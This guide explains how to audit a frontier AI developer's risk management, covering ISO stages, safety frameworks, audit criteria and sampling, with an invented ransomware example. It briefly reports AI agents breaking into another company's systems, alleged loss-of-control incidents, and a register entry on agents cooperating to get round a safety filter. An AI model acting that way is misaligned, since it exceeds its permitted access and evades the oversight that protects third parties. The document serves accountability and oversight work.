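# Auditing an AI developer's risk management, stage by stage

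## What the risk management cycle is and what an audit of it does

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do. A criminal may use such a model to write malicious software, a thief may copy it, or it may take actions that nobody asked for. Risk management is the work of finding such risks, judging how large they are and reducing them to a level the company accepts. Models and circumstances change, so the company has to keep repeating these stages, which makes them a cycle. An audit is an independent, evidence-based check, against stated criteria, of what an organisation claims or has to do. An auditor of the risk management cycle checks whether the company carried out each stage, and did so well enough that it can rely on the result in the next stage.

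### The stages

Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. *Risk management* (2018), usually cited as ISO 31000, is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and gives guidelines for any organisation and any type of risk. A third edition is in draft, but the 2018 text is still current. *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is published by ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical standards, and is written for people who write safety standards for products.

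ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A late product launch is therefore a risk only under ISO 31000. The documents also differ on who decides how much risk is too much. Under ISO 31000, the organisation specifies the amount and type of risk it may take. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society".

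*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the order of its stages from ISO 31000 and, because it focuses on safety, bases their content on Guide 51. The table follows its five stages.

| Stage | What the company starts with | What it does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Its objectives, its obligations, the setting in which people will use the model | Sets the scope and the risk criteria | A rule for how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it |
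| Identification | The scope and the criteria | Finds and describes risk sources, possible events, existing controls and consequences | Entries in a risk register |
| Analysis | The register and the available evidence, including tests of the model | Estimates likelihood and severity, and how well existing controls work | A level of risk, with its uncertainty |
| Evaluation | The level of risk and the criteria | Compares the two | A decision: do nothing more, mitigate, analyse further, keep the present controls or rethink the objectives |
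| Mitigation | The risks that the company found unacceptable | Chooses measures, puts them in place and checks their effect | The residual risk, which goes back to evaluation |

Monitoring and review run alongside all five stages, as do recording and reporting. ISO also notes that the process is iterative in practice, although it is presented as a sequence.

Risk management terms vary in meaning between standards. In Guide 51, "risk analysis" includes identifying hazards, while ISO 31000 makes identification a separate step. ISO 31000 also uses the term "risk treatment", which includes buying insurance or knowingly keeping the risk. Neither protects a victim, so Ziosi and colleagues prefer "mitigation", meaning a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm.

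### One risk carried through the cycle

Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes computer code. The figures below are inventions for illustration.

In planning, the company sets the scope as the public release through a website and a programming interface. It sets a risk tolerance of at most one additional ransomware attack a year that interrupts care at a hospital. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

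During identification, staff open an entry in the risk register, the record of identified risks with their sources, assumptions and owners. The source is the model's skill at writing and repairing malicious code. The event is that a criminal group with no programmer of its own builds working ransomware with the model's help. The consequence is that a hospital loses its records and turns ambulances away. The company has already put one control in place by training the model to refuse such requests.

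In the analysis stage, the company estimates that 200 such groups try each year and that 1% succeed without the model, or two attacks a year. Tests of the model and expert judgement suggest that 3.5% would succeed with it, or seven attacks a year. The difference of five attacks a year is the marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline. The baseline here is a world in which the groups have only existing tools.

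Evaluation is short. Five is more than one, so the company can't release the model as it stands.

For mitigation, ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Guards can fail or people can get round them, and users may ignore instructions, whereas a safe design tends to stay safe. The nearest thing to safe design here would be to leave malicious code out of the training data, but it is too late to do that for this model. The company instead adds a guard, a filter that flags suspicious conversations. Human reviewers read each flagged conversation within 24 hours and close the account if necessary. Trials suggest that this stops nine in ten of the additional attacks, leaving a residual risk (the risk that remains after mitigation) of half an attack a year. The company compares that with its tolerance and releases the model.

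Staff then monitor the risk by counting flagged conversations and following reports of attacks on hospitals. They reopen the register entry if the numbers drift or a new version of the model comes out.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with the international standards.

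Each stage has some counterpart in the developers' frameworks. To identify risks, the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or with cyberattacks, rather than an open search. OpenAI adds a risk to its list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Analysis consists largely of model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Risk evaluation, in ISO's sense, means comparing a risk with the criteria, and here developers compare the model's measured ability with a threshold. Model evaluation is therefore distinct from risk evaluation and provides evidence for it. Mitigation depends on the threshold. Anthropic attached a set of safeguards to each of its levels, and Meta tied its thresholds to stopping development, withholding release or releasing.

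The main departure from the standards is the capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers stated mitigations once reached. ISO's risk criteria refer to likelihood and consequences. Civil aviation's criterion, for example, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Ziosi and colleagues found that the developers' thresholds were mostly qualitative descriptions of a scenario, linked to risk only implicitly. They also could not tell whether levels with the same number in two domains represent the same amount of risk.

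The ransomware case shows that a capability threshold leaves out the number of groups attempting attacks. The threshold captures something like the jump in success rate from 1% to 3.5%. If 20 groups try each year, that jump means half an additional attack a year, which is within the tolerance. If 20,000 groups try, it means 500. The model's ability and its result against the threshold are the same in both cases.

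There is a case for the shortcut, because a developer can measure a model's abilities before release, when there is no record of attacks to study. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends such "if-then commitments" as early versions that companies try out and improve, like a first product release. He argues that mature risk research could take decades, and that critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists and eventually resolves its open questions, than to complain of a lack of rigour. An auditor can use that advice, because revisions leave a record. But a company that releases a model because it fell below a threshold has still made a judgement about likelihood and severity, even if nobody wrote it down, and the auditor has to find out what it was.

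The frameworks also include practices that general standards such as ISO 31000 lack. Ziosi and colleagues point to early-warning tests that trigger deeper ones, channels for reporting serious incidents, and stress tests by outsiders.

### How an audit differs from other checks

People use "audit" loosely in this field. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, counts model tests by the research organisation METR as audits, but adds that METR does not see itself as an auditor. An evaluator tests a model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says it is very difficult to make sure that the results are informative outside the specific test settings. An auditor examines how the company produced and used the results, including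 whether the test addressed the risk in the register and whether anyone with the power to delay the release read the results in time.

In a red-team exercise, people try to make a model or its safeguards fail. If they succeed, a weakness exists, but they may fail only because they ran out of time or ideas. Developers cite red-teaming both as a way to discover new risks and as a way to test mitigations, so an auditor needs to know which purpose a given exercise served.

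A procedural compliance check establishes whether staff followed the written steps. An audit includes this check but has to go further, because staff can follow a bad procedure perfectly. Schuett gives another reason, which is that the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Several frameworks contained promises to pause development if safeguards proved inadequate, and a pause would cost the developer a great deal.

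An auditor compares evidence with a criterion and reports any gap as a finding, along with its cause and consequence. The criterion is the rule, standard or commitment that the company has to meet. ISO 31000 is a weak criterion on its own because it consists of guidelines, which ISO says can guide audit programmes but can't be used for certification. Laws, contracts and the developer's own framework are firmer criteria. Evidence is anything that shows what happened, such as logs, minutes, test results and interviews.

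In the ransomware case, again with invented figures, the criterion is the company's rule that reviewers read every flagged conversation within 24 hours. The review log for six months contains 1,200 flagged conversations, and reviewers opened 420 of them in time. The cause is that managers had moved most of the reviewers to a product launch. The consequence is that the estimate of nine attacks stopped in ten no longer has support, because it assumed that accounts would close within a day.

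This control passes a test of design effectiveness because it would achieve its purpose if carried out as written. It fails a test of operating effectiveness, which measures whether staff carried it out, and whether it worked, over the period under audit. An auditor who read only the policy would have passed it. ISO allows for this kind of failure, warning that even carefully designed treatments might not produce the expected outcomes.

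### Who audits

Many listed companies, and banks in particular, divide risk management according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, who have the main responsibility for managing its risks. At an AI developer, these would be the research and product teams. The second line, often compliance or security staff, supplies expertise and monitors and challenges the first line. The third line is internal audit, a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

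The reporting line matters because most directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell directors what they want to hear. A chief risk officer reports to the board on the level of risk, and the head of internal audit reports on how far the board can trust that account.

Schuett argues that frontier developers need an internal audit team. The team could find risk management practices that don't work, for example by checking how the company chooses which evaluations to run, or by questioning how results were interpreted when the people who built the model also tested it. It could also give the board more accurate information. He cites the OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld information from them, though Schuett doubts anyone can tell what an internal audit team would have changed.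 Finally, employees could raise concerns with the team in confidence. Based on the public information he had up to 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team.

Schuett concedes that internal audit has three limits. First, it adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws in the methods and added weeks or months. Second, senior managers can compromise the audit team's independence through informal influence, however well the organisation chart protects it. Third, the benefit depends on whether individual auditors are able and willing to spot a bad practice, and few people know both auditing and AI.

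He holds that the limits do not outweigh the benefits. This is reasonable, but the studies he cites, which link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, looked at companies whose auditors had established methods. He says no such methods existed for frontier AI. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, have since examined the options. They distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it (access controls, logging, incident response) and of governance (who may approve or stop a release). Audits of the model come closest to the source of danger, but their results become outdated fastest and they delay releases most.

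External auditors and regulators work outside the company, which gives some protection against capture. But auditors who depend on the developer for access and fees are not fully independent, and NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic and potential conflicts of interest. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that external auditing was mostly limited to tests of particular model abilities and to security certificates. They found little sign that anyone outside was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, but critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the scope very narrow. Regulators have so far left much to the companies. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories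 to assign responsibility for assessing their risk processes and to report the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets them choose who does the work.

### Why the audit goes stage by stage

A sound decision procedure will produce a bad decision from a bad input without any visible fault, so an auditor who saves effort by examining only the release decision could miss the problem.

Suppose the testers in the ransomware case made little effort at elicitation, which means drawing out the most the model can do. They gave it no software tools and only one attempt per task, so the analysts estimated a success rate of 1.5% when the true rate was 3.5%. From that estimate, the analysts correctly calculated three attacks a year with the model and two without it, and the release committee correctly noted that one additional attack was within the tolerance. Nobody therefore installed the filter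 or hired the reviewers. The committee's minutes would look exemplary, even though the model would actually lead to five additional attacks a year.

The harm from leaving a risk out of the register is even harder to notice. For example, staff might consider only customers and overlook a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere. The filter and the reviewers work on the company's own servers, so they have no effect on a stolen copy. Monitoring would not detect misuse of the copy either, because the company monitors only its own traffic.

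The auditor tests each stage on its own evidence, then tests the handovers between stages, which can fail even when both stages are sound. Ziosi and colleagues describe the clearest case in the published frameworks, in which a developer runs careful evaluations and sets a definite threshold but never explains how a test score translates into likelihood and severity.

Nobody can say how often such failures occur, because no body of completed audits covers the whole cycle at frontier developers. The available evidence varies in strength. Some failures at developers are on record through the developer's own disclosures, an outside investigation or an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and California has since sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges this was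 one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An incident proves that something got past the controls, but it rarely shows which stage was at fault. The lawsuit's count remains an allegation until a court has tested it.

Other failures are inferred from published documents. Ziosi and colleagues' comparison relied on such documents, as did the nonprofit SaferAI's scores of developers' frameworks, reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company may do work that it doesn't publish, so something missing from its documents may not be missing from its practice. The remaining evidence comes from aviation, medicine, finance and other industries with longer records. An auditor can use it to decide where to look first, but not to determine whether a given AI developer has the same fault.

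## Setting the scope, the criteria and the samples

Before testing any stage, an auditor must decide which parts of the company to examine, which rules to hold it to and how many records to check. Each choice limits what the audit can find. For example, an auditor who leaves out a model that only staff use will not find its faults, however careful the later tests are.

### Scope: a model, a system or the whole company

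An audit can cover a single model, the systems around it, the company's governance or all of these. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of the surrounding systems to cost less than audits of a model, since ordinary IT and security auditors have most of the skills needed. Committees and lines of authority change least, so a governance audit stays valid longest and costs the least. But an audit at one level doesn't cover the others. For example, an audit of a model's behaviour doesn't show whether its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are safe from theft, and an audit of the release committee doesn't show whether the filter works.

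In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should treat the whole company as the main unit of analysis, even when an audit covers only part of it. This is meant to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor judges a part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the company from it. They describe four ways this can happen.

Auditing only a developer's most visible system is a mistake that has been called portfolio blindness. Besides its public product, a developer has research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers and internal tools with broader permissions. A good result for the public product doesn't extend to any of these. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that recent high-profile incidents involved models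 that the developers had not deployed publicly. An auditor can guard against missing such models by listing models from the records of what the company's computers ran and comparing that list with the one the company supplies.

Configuration drift can make a system behave differently over time, for example when the company changes the model's standing instructions, gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or routes some users' requests to another model. An auditor who tests a separate copy therefore has to confirm that its settings match those in public use. The report also has to state which changes would make its conclusion out of date.

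An auditor can also make the mistake of judging components separately, without considering how they interact. A model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation and still contribute to the same harm when software strings together many of its actions over a long task. The auditor can also overestimate the risk, since a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. The auditor therefore has to test the assembled system under realistic conditions.

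The last error is to test security only at the public interface. A company may protect that interface well and leave its training computers or stored weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. In the ransomware case, an auditor who made this error would have praised the filter, even though it cannot stop someone from misusing a stolen copy of the model.

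To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. A large training run or internal deployment uses a lot of computing power, so hardware usage records should show it even if nobody has announced it. If the company can't account for its computing power, it may not understand its own activities, or it may be misleading the auditor. Governance evidence shows who wrote a document and what they stood to gain, which helps the auditor judge the other evidence.

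The scope also needs a list of risks. Brundage and colleagues propose deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They deliberately leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills that they hand over to AI. They compared the list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. Every incident that fell outside it either did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The comparison is a useful check on known harms, but past incidents are little guide to a catastrophe with no precedent.

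The argument for looking at the whole company is sound as logic, though Brundage and colleagues don't measure how often a narrow audit misleads anyone. Many of the contributors also work for organisations that assess AI developers and might gain from broader audits. They concede that an audit of the whole company is hard to achieve in practice. A narrow audit is still worth having if its scope is clear, as in this invented statement:

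> The audit covers the coding model on the public website and API from 1 January to 30 June, with the filter settings then in use. It does not cover use by staff, versions adapted for customers or how the model's weights are stored.

### Criteria: the framework, a standard or the law

The developer's own framework is the most natural criterion. It covers the company's actual models, and managers can hardly object to being held to their own commitments. Its weakness is that the company wrote those commitments and can change them.

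Standards come from outside the company, but they tend to be general. Companies can obtain certification against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, but not against ISO 31000. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering model development. They describe the standard as a check on whether management processes exist, which does not establish whether the people involved understand what they are building.

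The main laws on frontier AI are binding, but they rely heavily on the developer's framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add outside checks on how developers use their frameworks.

| Source | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria; assign responsibility for checking the risk process and report the results to the board | A voluntary way to show compliance with the binding AI Act; many frontier developers have signed |
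| California SB 53 | Publish a framework that also covers internal use of models; fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report serious incidents, much as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit and, for the largest developers, regular assessments of adequacy | A bill in the House of Representatives |

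These sources don't cover the same risks. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU Code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers harms from people's interaction with AI. The California and New York laws fully cover only information security and leave out interaction harms. An auditor who relied on California's law alone would have no criterion for assessing a chatbot that encouraged users to harm themselves.

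The FRONTIER Act distinguishes whether a developer follows its framework from whether that framework is adequate, two questions that people often confuse. A large developer (revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years) would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer (revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over the same period) would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether the framework and the company's practices were adequate. That organisation would report at least every six months.

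A company with a poor framework could still pass the compliance audit. The adequacy assessment should catch this, but it is much harder to carry out. Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh these benefits and risks. Each organisation would propose its own methods, and a Commerce Department official would approve them before granting a licence.

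The bill is not yet law, so an auditor can use its wording but can't find a company in breach of it. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July 2026, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that its sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. The original text would have barred states from adding their own obligations in the areas it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the revised version summarized on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, but its text had not appeared by the end of the month. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports mandatory outside audits without endorsing the whole bill.

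### What a vague commitment costs

California's fines make a framework's wording important. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They also found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development.

Suppose a company's framework says, "We may consider pausing deployment, as appropriate, if risks become severe." Tests show a sharp rise in the model's ability to write malicious code, and the company releases it the next day without a meeting. The auditor can't report a breach, because "may consider" doesn't require anyone to consider a pause and the framework never defines "severe". If the framework had instead said, "If the model passes the malicious-code threshold, the safety committee will meet and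 vote before any release," the company would have broken its commitment, and the auditor could cite the missing minutes as evidence.

If the auditor has only the vague version of the commitment, they can't find the company in breach, and a clean result means almost nothing. A company that fears fines also has a reason to promise less. One remedy is to ask the company, before the tests begin, to write down who makes the decision and what result triggers it. If managers can't agree on an answer, the auditor can report that the commitment has no settled meaning, which is a fault in its design.

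### Turning a clause into tests

A clearer clause still needs work before anyone can test it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists what a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company goes about "Reviewing the results of such assessment and such mitigation to determine" whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. If a developer has copied this clause into its framework, the auditor can break it into assertions that could each turn out to be false.

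| Assertion | Evidence | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company assessed every frontier model that it released or used internally | A list of models from computing records, matched to assessment reports | Any model on the list without an assessment |
| The version assessed was the version people used | Version numbers and settings on the test date and the release date | A relevant difference that nobody assessed |
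| The reviewers had the results before they decided | Dates on the reports, messages and minutes | A decision that came before the results |
| Someone with authority made a decision on internal use as well as on release | The record of who may decide, and a record for each decision | Staff began using the model before anyone approved internal use |
| The reviewers considered the mitigations as well as the test results | Papers for the meeting, minutes, interviews with those present | No sign that reviewers saw evidence on whether the mitigations worked |

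The auditor should settle the last column before looking at the evidence, since it is easy to excuse a gap once the company has explained it. Even when split into five assertions, the clause doesn't say which result should stop a release, so a company could meet all five and still release a dangerous model.

### The desk review

Next the auditor reads the company's documents to learn what it has promised, where the promises are vague and how they have changed. In a SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues did this from the outside for much of the industry. They scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasoning and suggestions, so a reader can check any judgement against the framework.

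The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
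| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow practices from other industries. An auditor can fairly ask why a developer lacks a practice that a competitor has already adopted. In risk analysis, however, even the best commitments combined reach only 39%, and some of the methods may not exist yet.

Some gaps are common to almost the whole industry. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and all of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control over a model, they mostly described research directions instead of safeguards. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them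 lower their standards together.

Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Outsiders can have a hard time telling a sensible adjustment from a retreat, especially without a log of changes. An auditor with access to the company can compare the versions line by line, ask who approved each change and see what decisions were pending when it was made. A threshold raised the week before a model would have crossed it deserves more attention than one raised after a year of research. The auditor also has to judge each decision against the version in force when it was made. The FRONTIER Act would help by making large developers publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change.

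The study is based on documents, which may not match practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean a company controls a third of its risk. A company with a low score may pass a compliance audit more easily than one with a higher score, because it has promised less. The auditor should investigate each gap in the next stage of work. For instance, if the framework doesn't specify who can veto a release, the minutes may show whether anyone ever has.

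### Which evidence to trust

Evidence is generally stronger the less it depends on the word of the people under audit. The usual order, from weakest to strongest, is interviews, documents, observation, system logs and re-performance, where the auditor repeats the work and compares the result.

In the ransomware case, the auditor wants to know whether reviewers read flagged conversations within 24 hours. A manager says in an interview that they do, but the manager may be describing the policy or repeating what someone else said. The written procedure proves only that the company adopted the rule, and a signed weekly report proves only that somebody claimed to follow it. The auditor can watch the reviewers work for a day, but people take more care when they are observed, and one day may not be typical.

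The system log is better, because it covers the whole period and software records the times as events happen. But entries may be missing, someone may be able to edit them, and a reviewer can open a conversation without reading it. The auditor gets the strongest evidence by submitting test conversations that should trigger the filter, timing the response and checking the decision. These tests cover only the cases the auditor thought to try, so they work best alongside the log.

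Some of this evidence is sensitive. Gomez and colleagues note that technical information, such as logs and code, supports better assurance than policies and organisation charts, but also raises the risk of a leak. Auditors should ask for enough evidence to test the assertion and explain in the report what they could not obtain.

Disagreements between sources are worth following up. In the ransomware case, the log showed that reviewers opened only 420 of 1,200 conversations in time. If the manager sincerely believed they had opened them all, the company has a reporting problem as well as a staffing problem.

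The order changes when an auditor is checking what somebody understands. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A log can show that an engineer approved a change, but not that the engineer knew what it did. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an auditor.

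The auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team. The team then gets short notice of a meeting of at most perhaps 90 minutes. Its members have to explain the design, the results and the ways the work could fail, without using AI to produce the answers. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer adequately. Nobody has to explain model behavior that the whole field doesn't understand. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap.

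There are reasons to doubt how well this proposal would work. A confident speaker may seem to understand more than a nervous one, and a team may learn the material after receiving notice. Bodkin and colleagues try to address both problems by allowing for anxiety and language, and by looking for records that someone understood the work when the company approved it. They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff check AI's work more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking. That result is encouraging, but the experiment's setting was very different from a modern AI laboratory.

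### How many records to check

Some tests need no sample. A short program can compare the times of all 1,200 flagged conversations. But a person has to judge whether a reviewer made the right decision on each one, and that takes time, so the auditor draws a sample.

Suppose the control failed in a share *p* of all cases, which auditors call the deviation rate. The chance that one randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* items in a sample are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one deviation is therefore:

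1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5% of items deviate, a sample of 25 will contain no deviations about 28% of the time (0.95^25 ≈ 0.28) and at least one about 72% of the time. With 59 items, the chance of at least one rises to about 95%.

Bodkin and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how many comprehension audits a company needs. The table gives their figures for deviation rates of 5%, 10% and 25%, and adds a 1% row and a 95% column calculated from the formula.

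| Deviation rate | 50% chance of detection | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |

An auditor who checks 25 items and finds them all sound can't conclude that the deviation rate is below 5%, since that result is common even when the rate is 5%. If 59 items are all sound, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on how much harm a deviation could cause. Among 1,200 flagged conversations, a 5% rate would mean 60 wrong decisions, and one of them might involve a group that goes on to attack a hospital. If a single failure could do that much damage, the auditor should test for a lower rate, which requires a larger sample.

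The formula works only if the auditor draws at random from the whole period. Suppose a log covers 20 weeks, with 60 conversations a week, and the reviewers got every conversation wrong in one week and none wrong in the others. The overall deviation rate is 5%, and a random sample of 25 from the full log will usually include at least one of the errors. An auditor who picks one week at random and checks 25 conversations from it has only a 5% chance of finding any. Sampling also can't reveal conversations missing from the log, so the auditor has to check separately that the log is complete.

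Random sampling suits controls that run hundreds or thousands of times in much the same way, but companies make few release decisions. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of one major model release about every 110 days, or three to four a year. Even if a company made 12 release decisions in a year and skipped its review for one of them, an auditor who sampled four would have only a one in three chance of picking it. The decisions also differ from one another, so an auditor who found 11 good ones could infer little about the twelfth. The auditor should examine all of them, including approvals for internal use.

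For work between these extremes, the auditor can combine random and risk-based selection. Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors choose contributions because they are important or new, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed them properly. Risk-based selection finds more problems for the same effort, but it can't show how common they are. If an auditor picks 20 rushed projects and eight fail, the company's overall failure rate could still be far below 40%. A random sample can show that rate and whether it changes over time. The auditor can also draw at random from each department, so that the sample includes small teams.

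If 25% of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits in three months give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the company would need 90 audits, so Bodkin and colleagues rely more on warning signs when failures are rare. They also let auditors drop a contribution after a first look if the risk seems low, as long as the auditors record the reason. Auditors may not drop a randomly drawn contribution, because the sample would then no longer represent all contributions.

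The figures in the table also depend on the auditor recognising every failure, which is unlikely in an oral examination. If the auditor notices only half the failures, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and the number of audits needed for a 99% chance of detection rises from 17 to 35.

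## Testing whether the risks have been identified

An auditor can sample a risk register to check whether its entries are sound, but the sample won't reveal risks that nobody entered. To find those, the auditor has to compare the register with other sources, such as published lists of risks, a second team's work, or records of incidents and staff concerns. This comparison can reveal gaps in the register, but it can't prove that the register is complete, because nobody has a complete list of the risks that a frontier model poses.

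### The register and its history

Ziosi and colleagues want a register to record the risks, the scope of the search and the assumptions behind it, the methods staff used, and the changes between versions. A list of risks alone doesn't show an auditor where staff looked.

Some sources of risk, such as pathogens, are dangerous by nature. Others, such as poor data or confusion over who may make a decision, do harm only through the way people organise their work. If every listed risk starts from a dangerous capability of the model, staff have probably not looked at the company itself as a source of risk.

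Each risk also needs an owner. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends copying financial institutions, where one person follows each type of risk and the owners meet regularly as a committee. This was not standard practice in AI at the time. An auditor can ask owners what they last changed in the risk register and why.

The history often tells the auditor more than the current version. Suppose the company in the ransomware case has this one (an invention, like the other figures for that company):

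| Date | Change | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Staff open 30 entries | Same as for the previous model |
| 3 March | Staff add theft of the model's weights | A security engineer raised it |
| 20 April | Staff close "several agents cooperate to get round the filter" | No test available |
| 22 April | The committee approves the release | |

In three months, staff added one risk, and only because an engineer spoke up. Two days before the release, they closed another risk for a reason unrelated to its likelihood or severity. Neither fact proves a failure, since staff may have checked all 30 old entries and found that they still applied. The auditor should ask for notes from any such check.

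### Comparison with outside lists

The auditor can compare the register with the EU Code of Practice, other developers' frameworks and the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from published classifications. For each risk on an outside list, the auditor notes whether the register includes it, excludes it with a reason or doesn't mention it. Only the unmentioned risks need an immediate explanation. A company whose model produces only text doesn't need an entry on voice cloning, but it should have considered the risk.

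The comparison should cover sources of risk as well as types of harm. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the sources in the EU Code include a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) and the context of its use. A register can include every harm on the Code's list but consider only capabilities as a source.

Outside lists have gaps too. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, warn that a classification of risks will almost always miss some, even though it takes a lot of work (Google DeepMind's list of risks from language models had 23 authors). Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep at least two complementary classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them every three to six months.

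Agreement between developers is weak evidence that they have identified the risks, because they read one another's frameworks and may all miss the same ones. A company could also pass a comparison with the MIT AI Risk Repository by pasting the whole repository into its risk register. The auditor should therefore check whether the entries mention the actual tools, users and controls of the model being audited.

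### The techniques behind the list

The auditor next asks how staff produced the register. The table describes six techniques they might have used.

| Technique | What the team does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structured what-if technique (SWIFT) | Goes through the system with prompts such as "timing" or "amount" and asks "what if?" | Anything that neither the prompts nor the participants bring up |
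| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Applies words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process, to find departures from the design | Harm from a process that works as designed |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Splits the system into parts and asks how each could fail, why and with what effect | Harm from interactions between parts that each work |
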